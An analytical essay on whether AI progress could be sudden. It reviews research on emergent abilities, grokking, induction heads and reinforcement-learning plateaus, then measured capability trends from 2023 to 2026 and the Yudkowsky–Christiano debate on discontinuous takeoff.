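In an example from around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a commenter on Sempere's post estimated that a secret American AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, roughly ten thousand times as much as the AI projects of the day. At the rate computation for the largest models had been growing, this would have been a jump of slightly less than four years. If computation grows fourfold a year instead, the jump is about 6.6 years, still below AI Impacts' ten-year cutoff.

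## Experiments on sudden change in neural networks

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. An ability could appear suddenly during the training of one model, or as developers build larger models. These are separate possibilities, because a model might gain an ability suddenly halfway through training even if each larger model ends up only slightly better than the last.

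### Abilities that appear with scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted test scores against the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On two- and three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, the amount used for the 13-billion-parameter model, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better. They called such a change a phase transition, citing Huberman and Hogg's 1987 paper.

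It was hard to tell why a model lacked an ability. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on one version of Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without that redesign.

These charts have wide gaps between models. PaLM's jump came between two versions whose training computation differed roughly tenfold, and the charts cannot show whether the ability would have risen gradually in between. At fourfold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

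### How the scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, then

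chance of a correct answer = p^L

Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all be right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. The table shows what happens if the per-step error rate halves every year.

| Year | Errors per 100 steps | All 50 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5% |
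| 2 | 5 | 8% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 28% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 73% |

The model seems to gain the ability suddenly after year 2, although its error rate has been falling at the same pace throughout. A small test makes the change look even more sudden, because with 100 tasks, the model in year 1 would score zero about 60% of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy jumped with model size when they counted only perfect answers, but performance improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by how many digits were wrong. A larger test showed that the small models scored above chance even when only perfect answers counted.

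They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. This figure would be weaker evidence if most of the tests used those two rules. Rescoring provides better evidence. When the team rescored Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice questions using the probabilities the models gave to each option, the jumps disappeared.

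Some jumps still appear when a smoother score is used. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted results against loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On two exams, MMLU and C-Eval, performance started to improve only once loss fell below a certain level, even when the score was the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. However, part of the jump on MMLU comes from models learning to answer in multiple-choice format, so the jump may exaggerate how suddenly they gain knowledge.

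### When every step has to be right

Whether the smoother score is the right one depends on the task. A translator can use a draft with two mistakes in 50 sentences, so partial credit describes its value well. But a computer program with two wrong lines may not run, and an AI system that handles payments unsupervised can do serious damage with one mistake. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is also about how scores relate to real mastery of a task.

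For work of this kind, users do experience the sudden rise shown in the table, but a researcher who tracks errors per step could predict it. The rise also depends on the length of the task. When accuracy per step goes from 90% to 99%, the longest task the model completes half the time grows from about 7 steps to 69. A particular job can go from impossible to routine within a few years while the range of possible jobs expands steadily.

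Correcting mistakes also raises the success rate. If a model with 90% accuracy per step learns to catch and repair four fifths of its errors, it performs like one with 98% accuracy, and its success on the 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 36%. Adding such checking all at once would produce a level jump without improving the model's first attempts.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that a network can learn its training examples perfectly long before it learns the rule behind them. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in modern language models, on arithmetic modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the networks could learn how the numbers were related only from the examples.

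In one run, the network trained on half of all the division problems and got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of solving the other half until about 100,000 steps, and solved nearly all of them only after close to a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed success grokking. The delay is more striking than the speed of the improvement, which may have taken up to nine tenths of the run. The improvement looks far more abrupt on a logarithmic time axis.

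Grokking typically occurred when the network had barely enough data to learn the rule. In another task, when 25% to 30% of the problems were used for training, each one-point reduction in that share lengthened the median learning time by 40% to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore make learning take five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, performance on the training problems and on new ones rose more or less together.

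*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) looked for gradual changes underlying the jump in accuracy. The network learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible problems, and its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The researchers examined its parameters and found that it turned each number into rotations around a circle and added the rotations, using five main frequencies.

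The researchers then measured how well the network performed with only those five frequencies and how much it relied on them. Both measures rose continuously before the jump. The network had first memorised its examples and then gradually built the rotation method. Accuracy on new problems rose sharply later, as weight decay, a training rule that pushes parameters towards zero, removed what the network had memorised.

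No one could have used these measures to foresee grokking the first time, because Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished method before they knew what to measure. Their explanation doesn't cover every case, since Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay. Grokking may also be less dramatic outside such puzzles. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports relatively weak forms of it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, under a somewhat unusual training setup.

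### Induction heads

Language models go through an abrupt change early in training. An attention head is a part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. For example, it helps a model complete the name "Dursley" in a passage from *Harry Potter* where the name has already appeared.

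*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers during training. It measured how well each model used earlier text by comparing its predictions of the 500th and 50th tokens in a passage. At first, a model typically gave the correct token at most 16% more probability at the 500th position than at the 50th. Between the model's 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth training tokens, this advantage grew to about 50%, where it stayed. Induction heads formed in the same period, which for large models came 1% to 2% of the way through training.

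An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that attaches to each token a record of the token before it. One-layer models have no earlier layer to do this, and they gained little from earlier text. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that each head had direct access to the preceding token, one-layer models gained the ability to use earlier text, and deeper models gained it sooner. Removing the induction heads from small models that had only attention layers eliminated nearly all of this ability. For large models, the evidence was only correlational, in some cases from just 15 points in training.

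### The role of chance

Most charts of ability against size show a single trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers from 200 random starts at each size. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed.

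No one-layer model could handle the longer numbers. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, which is a real threshold, and the success rate then rose gradually with size. Most runs just above the threshold still failed, so a researcher who trained only one model at each size would probably have placed the threshold too high. The split between successful and failed runs persisted under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule did not create it.

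Chance can produce a sudden jump in scores even when the average score rises steadily. Suppose a successful training run scores 90%, a failed run scores 5%, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises by 17 points with each increase in size. But someone who trains one model at each size has about a 98% chance of seeing at least one jump from 5% to 90%, and the size at which it appears depends on luck.

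Zhao and colleagues lacked the resources for hundreds of full training runs on larger models, so they took a Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters, replaced part of its upper layers with random values, and retrained it 80 times on each mixture of data. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, almost every model scored near zero. At 10% the models split into two groups, and above 20% they all did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times as large learned reliably at 10%. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment because it mostly tests whether a damaged model relearns the exam's format.

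Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten complete training runs at each of five sizes of the language model Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all twenty models at the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

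The ability appeared abruptly between one saved snapshot and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the snapshot before it, and this produced most of the improvement. The earlier model therefore lacked little except the right attention patterns. In an artificial task where each answer depended on 3 of 16 input bits, learning normally alternated between plateaus and sudden gains. When the researchers biased the network's attention towards the right bits, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

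### Sudden gains in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If every attempt fails, training has nothing to strengthen and the model learns nothing. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied this problem with programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen it before. A version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

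Training on a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The team then rewarded the model for each test case its program passed, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. Training succeeded when the team started with this per-test reward and then switched to pass-or-fail. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

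The long plateau makes sense because the model learns from its successes. Each training step used 768 attempts. With a success rate of 0.01%, the model would produce one correct program every 13 steps, but at 1% it would produce almost eight per step. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of the plateau and the jump in this kind of training.

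Sun and colleagues take their result as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model strategies it could not previously carry out. Critics argue that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable. The original model failed in all 12,800 attempts, but this is consistent with an average success rate of up to about 0.02%, so it may already have been able to succeed, though extremely rarely. For a user, though, the change from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding is a level jump. The jump was also narrow. In generalisation tests on another family of problems, trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations of familiar skills, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

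### Predicting a jump

One way to forecast an ability is to train a smaller model directly on the task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how Snell and colleagues measure how much this extra training lowers the scale at which the ability appears, then use the result to estimate when a larger model will have it without the extra training. The method works only up to a fourfold increase in scale. If scale means training computation, that gives about one year's warning at the growth rate used earlier.

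Induction heads can be forecast during training from a component that forms before them. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starts. The time at which a model formed the helper head, which records the preceding token, predicted almost exactly the order in which the models gained induction (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect). The typical warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of training.

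Howe then tested the rule on an artificial language in which the helper head was useful for another reason. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction could not develop, while a version that also used knowledge of how the mechanism fits together gave none. Howe recorded each prediction before the data existed, which guards against adjusting the rule afterwards. However, the work is a single-author preprint and tested only small models.

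This approach works only for an ability that researchers have already named and whose mechanism they understand. The abilities most useful to foresee may be ones that nobody has thought to test. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that there is no theory of which tasks models will master just by getting larger and which require a qualitative change inside the network.

### From many small jumps to takeoff

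Many abrupt gains can add up to smooth progress, as with the machine whose ten attributes doubled in different years. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose the first skill matters for the largest share of text, the second matters a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on.

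| Skills learned | Share of text still needing a missing skill | Improvement from the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 15 points |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006 points |

Each skill is learned suddenly, but after the first few, no single skill visibly changes overall performance. Learning ten times as many skills cuts the remaining failures to about a tenth, which matches the smooth power-law curves seen in language models. Michaud and colleagues found tentative support for this pattern in the skills of real models. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work that split a language model's loss by type of example and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), different abilities also grok at different times as large models train.

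Sudden gains in separate abilities don't average out if many of those abilities depend on one missing part. Induction heads come closest to this, since they improve predictions across all kinds of text and their formation causes a visible bump in the total loss. But they form so early in training that every large model has them long before its release, so comparisons of finished models show no jump. Reinforcement learning could produce a jump between releases, because a developer can apply it to a finished model and release the improved version soon afterwards.

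A discontinuous takeoff would require a jump in something much broader than adding long numbers or solving one family of puzzles. None of these experiments measured an ability as general as doing AI research, or expressed the size of a jump in years of progress at the past rate. They make it plausible that a model could abruptly acquire a missing component of such an ability, but they give no estimate of how much else would improve at the same time.

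The scoring argument may apply more directly. A research project is a long chain of steps, and if most mistakes ruin the whole project, AI could go from almost never completing projects to usually completing them while its error rate falls steadily. Developers would see this coming if they recorded errors at each step, but if they counted only completed projects, they would see almost nothing until the change was under way.

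## Measured AI progress from 2023 to 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the broadest long record of what released models can do, which makes it the natural place to look for a jump in general ability. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the standard version, each question has a difficulty, b, and each model has an ability, θ:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

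The parameter *a* measures how sharply a question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers that question correctly half the time. The method can place two models on one scale even if they were never given the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. On Epoch's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

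### The break of 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. In a later analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the leading reasoning models and the leading models without reasoning training. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the line for the other models rises by 6.

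The new trend line is also higher than the old one. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the new line was at 137.3 and the old one at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also finds a one-off jump followed by growth two to three times as fast. AI capabilities therefore seem to have both jumped and begun to grow faster, but the faster growth has mattered more. By September 2026, it had added about 15 points to what the old trend would have produced, while the jump had added about 5.

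April 2024 is an odd date for the break, since the first reasoning models came out five months later, but the method may explain it. A fitted line that can bend but not jump has to steepen early to reach the higher scores that came later. Epoch's two separate lines cross in February 2024 when extended backwards, so a jump in September followed by faster growth could easily look like a bend in the spring.

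The size of the rate change depends heavily on whether GPT-4 is included. The Decoder points out that GPT-4 was an outlier when it launched in March 2023. It led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. Epoch's line for the earlier, slower period starts with GPT-4, and that flat year lowers its slope to 6.4 points a year. A line through the other nine leading models without reasoning training rises by 10.7 points a year, which makes the later rate only a third faster. Neither slope is obviously the right baseline, because starting just after a flat year is no more neutral than starting at an outlier. The jump in September 2024 is about 5 points with either line.

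GPT-4 may have been a bigger jump than any model since. It scored 126 on the ECI, while a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo released three months later scored 113. At 8 points a year, that difference is about 20 months of progress. But Epoch warns that ECI estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain, so the trend before GPT-4 is hard to establish.

Epoch also tested whether the acceleration appears outside the ECI. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. The ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests all showed an acceleration, but an index built from WeirdML did not. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed an acceleration there.

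The three measures that accelerated emphasize programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to use. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement among three unrelated measures would be. Several curves that steepen continuously also predicted the data well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

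### GPT-6 Astra against the trend

Since the break, the best ECI score has stayed close to a straight line. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its newer GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the model. At 14 points a year, the score would have reached about 165 by then, so Astra was about 2 points ahead of trend, or less than two months of progress. Epoch's trend line, fitted only to earlier models, predicts 165.3 for Astra's release date, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8.

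Re-estimation could account for part of the 2 points. Scores shift when Epoch adds models or tests, and Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 in one edition of the data and 153.1 in another. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven new benchmarks entered the index around July. The scores of the best models are also less certain than those of models close to GPT-5, which defines a fixed point on the scale. The 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, the leader before Astra. A jump of a few months' progress could be hard to detect with an interval that wide.

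AI Impacts' ten-year cutoff for a substantial discontinuity is of little use here, because ten years of progress at 14 points a year is 140 points, more than twice the gap between Meta's LLaMA-65B (February 2023) and Astra. A 14-point jump would count as only one year of progress, but it would cover the gap between OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026).

### A second break at Anthropic

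The newest measurements come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. It found that scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that released models alone could instead show a single step at Claude Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress, though he was always sceptical of this. The trend since October 2025 is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. A step that explained the whole difference over the year would have been about 14 points, or eleven months of progress at the earlier rate.

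Scores from three unreleased models are evidence against a one-time jump at Mythos without faster progress afterward. The models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and the scores kept climbing quickly after Mythos. But there may have been both a jump and faster progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, an informal reanalysis by dprkay (2026) found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data well.

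The estimate depends on the method, too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The public ECI data are just as sensitive to the period chosen. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), then by 16 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026). Extending the second period by 12 days to include Claude Fable 5 raises the pace to 22 points a year.

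People also disagree about the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance with research. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic was late to a change that OpenAI had already made. The industry's speed-up in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models show none at that time. Each company sped up once, by about twofold, and nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to cause it. If large-scale training in reasoning explains both speed-ups, Anthropic's faster rate gives no reason to expect another doubling.

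Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details could show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Infobae reports that METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A low baseline would exaggerate the acceleration.

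Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy applies when AI progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. The threshold is for human decisions, and nothing in the models has to change when progress reaches exactly twice the earlier rate.

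### Time horizons and the end of the scale

METR's time horizons have also grown faster in recent years, but how much faster depends on the start date of the fit. METR published the doubling times for different start dates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

| Period of the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
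| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

All three fits include the newest models, and the doubling time gets shorter as older models are excluded. An acceleration would produce this pattern, but a jump during 2024 could also steepen a line that starts that year. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

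Later models have time horizons close to the longest that METR's current tasks can measure, about 16 hours. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond them and METR has to extrapolate.

A real jump could therefore go undetected. A model with a horizon of 40 hours and one with a horizon of 400 would both complete nearly every task in the test, and METR could say little more than that both exceed 16 hours. An apparent jump could also be an artefact, because the test has so few very long tasks that success on one or two can change the estimate a lot. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings, or eleven months of progress at one doubling every 89 days.

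Such results can be hard to interpret, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR published three readings of Sol's time horizon in June 2026 but did not consider them robust. On the ECI, Sol scored 161.1, slightly below the 161.7 that GPT-5.5 Pro had reached in April, so a very high horizon for Sol would be weak evidence of a jump in general ability.

### Steep rises on single tests

Scores on individual benchmarks have changed far more sharply than the ECI. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to its organiser, the ARC Prize Foundation, the best AI score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

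A steady rise in ability can produce such a pattern because percentage scores cannot go below 0 or above 100. The table applies the formula for a correct answer, with a = 1, to a test whose questions are all equally difficult. The model's ability rises by 1 unit a month.

| Month | Ability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 2 | −3 | 5% |
| 4 | −1 | 27% |
| 6 | 1 | 73% |
| 8 | 3 | 95% |
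| 10 | 5 | 99% |

The score rises by only 4 points in the first two months but by 46 points between months 4 and 6, although ability grows equally fast in both periods. Converting the score into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers, removes this distortion. In the formula, log-odds equal a(θ − b), so they rise steadily when ability does.

On this scale, the best ARC-AGI-3 results are −5.3 in March, −0.8 in July and 0.5 in September. They rose by about 1 unit a month in both periods, so progress was fast but had no obvious jump between these dates. This check is rough because there are only three readings and the puzzles are not equally difficult. There is also no trend from before March 2026 to compare these results with, so we cannot convert the gain into years of past progress.

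The software around a model, called a harness, can matter as much as the model. It presents the task to the model, manages the model's memory and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI. That is roughly 70 points above the 30.16% that Opus 5 scored six weeks earlier, but more than half of the difference comes from the change of harness.

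A change in the questions can have a similar effect. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's collection of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of the 50 original problems at the collection's launch in July 2025. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including those in the easier tiers. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% across all tiers before the correction.

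The errors cannot explain most of the rise, because a strong model can still score well above 5% on a test with many mistakes in its answer key. In log-odds, the two results are about 6.6 units apart, an average of half a unit a month. Two dates are too few to show whether progress was steady in between. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A much more capable model could score only slightly higher, so a future jump in capability would barely change the score.

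### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the area where recent models have most clearly exceeded an earlier trend. In its May 2026 analysis, the UK AI Security Institute found that two models had substantially exceeded both trends it had previously fitted to AI performance on cyber tasks, but it was cautious about calling this a new trend.

The caution makes sense because it is hard to infer a growth rate from two models from about the same time. Suppose a cyber horizon doubles every four months and two new models are both at four times the expected value. There may have been a one-time jump equal to eight months of progress, after which the old rate continues. Or the horizon may have started doubling every two months, eight months before these models. Eight months after them, the horizon would be four times the old trend in the first case and 16 times in the second.

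A developer can also move above trend by spending much more on one model. Todd raises this possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* for a single strong result on agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. The result might come from an unusually large increase in training computation that the developer might be unable to sustain. Such a result would be a jump over time but could still fit the usual relationship between inputs and performance.

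The effects outside the laboratory have been more abrupt. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model's release, according to *The Epoch Brief*. This total depends on how much organisations use AI models as well as on how capable the models are. A model only somewhat better than its predecessor could find many flaws that had accumulated in old software, especially if many organisations started searching at once.

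### Stasis, jumps and the 2024 break

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) interprets this record as punctuated equilibrium. It divides the history of AI since 1943 into five eras and splits the present one, which began with the transformer in 2017, into shorter epochs. It cites the increase in the ECI's growth rate from about 8 to about 15 points a year as independent evidence for this pattern.

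But the ECI data show a change from one period of growth to another. At 8 points a year, the best score would have risen by about 19 points between December 2021, when Epoch's longer series begins, and April 2024. That is more than the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the years before the break were hardly stasis. Progress should also slow again after a punctuation, but the ECI kept rising at the new rate for two years.

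The year after GPT-4 looks more like stasis because OpenAI's large lead kept the best score flat while other companies improved quickly. Anthropic's best score rose by 7 points between July 2023 and February 2024, from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus. The second half of 2024 looks most like a burst, since the best score rose by 12.7 points between 20 June and 17 December. At the old rate of 6.4 points a year, that rise would have taken about two years instead of six months, so the jump was about 18 months. This is a high estimate because it uses the steepest stretch of the record and the lower of the two baselines.

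Baciak and colleagues also propose a mathematical test for a phase transition. They calculate the entropy of AI systems' usage shares, which is high when many systems have similar shares and low when one dominates. Under their test, a phase transition occurs when this entropy rises faster than a critical rate. They give no value for that rate and leave full calibration to future work.

This test measures the market, not what the models can do. If a single far better system replaced ten systems with equal shares, entropy would fall from 2.3 to 0, and the test would not register a transition. If one dominant system replaced another between two measurements, entropy would not change. The test could also detect a transition when a price cut spreads users across several systems of equal ability.

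The paper's examples mix these kinds of change. ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 transformed the way many people used AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1, a cheap reasoning model, in January 2025 upset assumptions about cost. According to Baciak and colleagues, R1's release erased $589 billion in market value. The model did not raise the best score on the ECI, since it scored 139.7, 3 points below OpenAI's o1 from the month before.

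## Arguments for and against a discontinuous takeoff

Measurements exist only for AI systems below the level at which a takeoff would begin. Predictions about what happens above that level rely on argument, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have made the best-known cases on the two sides. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The answer to the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* in the book's online supplement is "Probably."

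### Brains, uranium and aircraft

The supplement's main evidence is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains have the same major parts, and humans have no extra module for engineering. The most obvious anatomical difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. It grew gradually, yet only humans have been to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that more of nearly the same material took our ancestors past at least one threshold, and that the same could probably happen to AI.

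AI models become three or four times larger in seven to nine months, at the pace implied by the supplement's figures. It gives GPT-2 1.5 billion parameters and cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, about four years later. But the same figures count against the simplest version of the argument. A 1,200-fold increase contains five successive fourfold increases, and none of them produced a gap between AI and its predecessors like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

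Yudkowsky and Soares answer that AI may still lack something apes already had, such as good long-term memory, or that several abilities may all have to be good enough before the whole system works, as with the machine whose performance stays flat until its weakest attribute improves. They also accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, since models had some knowledge of both from the start. With so many possible thresholds, the argument can't be used to predict when a jump will come or how large it will be, and a smooth trend hardly counts against it, so it is more useful as a reason to prepare early than as a basis for a forecast.

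The supplement's other analogy is the nuclear chain reaction, in which adding a little uranium raises the multiplication factor from just below one to just above it. This changes the reaction's growth rate, as in the Chicago pile, so the analogy shows how a small addition can make a harmless system dangerous, but not that the system's power would jump.

Early aircraft are a closer match for a jump in usefulness. An aircraft with nine tenths of the lift it needs never leaves the ground. If research is like flight, an AI with most of the necessary skills might achieve little by itself, and developers could improve it for years without much effect on the world. However, a technology that has just crossed such a threshold can still be far from working well. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew sixteen years before any aeroplane crossed the Atlantic nonstop.

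### Christiano's reply

Christiano argued in 2018 that before anyone builds a machine that does something extremely well, someone usually builds one that does it slightly worse. The worse version is valuable, so people are paid to make it. If an AI that replaces a whole research team would earn $100 billion a year, and one that does half the team's work would earn $30 billion, companies that can sell the weaker system will not wait for the stronger one. By the time the better system arrives, the world has adapted to its predecessor, and the step between them is small.

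He explains the chimpanzee case by what evolution was selecting for. Chimpanzees' ancestors gained little from being good at technology, so easy improvements in that ability did not evolve. Once conditions changed and such skills helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, progress could be fast because so many easy improvements were available. AI developers are always looking for useful abilities, so they should find the easy improvements as they go.

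Developers differ less from evolution than they seem to. They train models to predict text or pass tests, and hope the models will also be good at other work. The ability to judge which experiments are worth running might be a by-product of this training, as the ability to do engineering was a by-product of selection for survival on the savannah. This ability could then lag for years and catch up quickly once somebody found a way to train it directly.

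Christiano's argument also depends on people noticing the right method early. A method whose early versions are weak may attract no money, but it can still overtake the leading method if it improves faster, as in the earlier example of two methods that cross. Such neglect seems less likely in AI than in most fields. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the leading companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

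Even so, a crowded field can overlook something important. In October 2025, Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, and two colleagues reviewed what had changed since January in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025). Training models to reason had helped raise the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, from about 5% to about 25%. The best score on the FrontierMath problems had risen from about 10% to about 25%. They write that these gains came largely without larger training runs, and take this as a sign that other clever techniques remain undiscovered.

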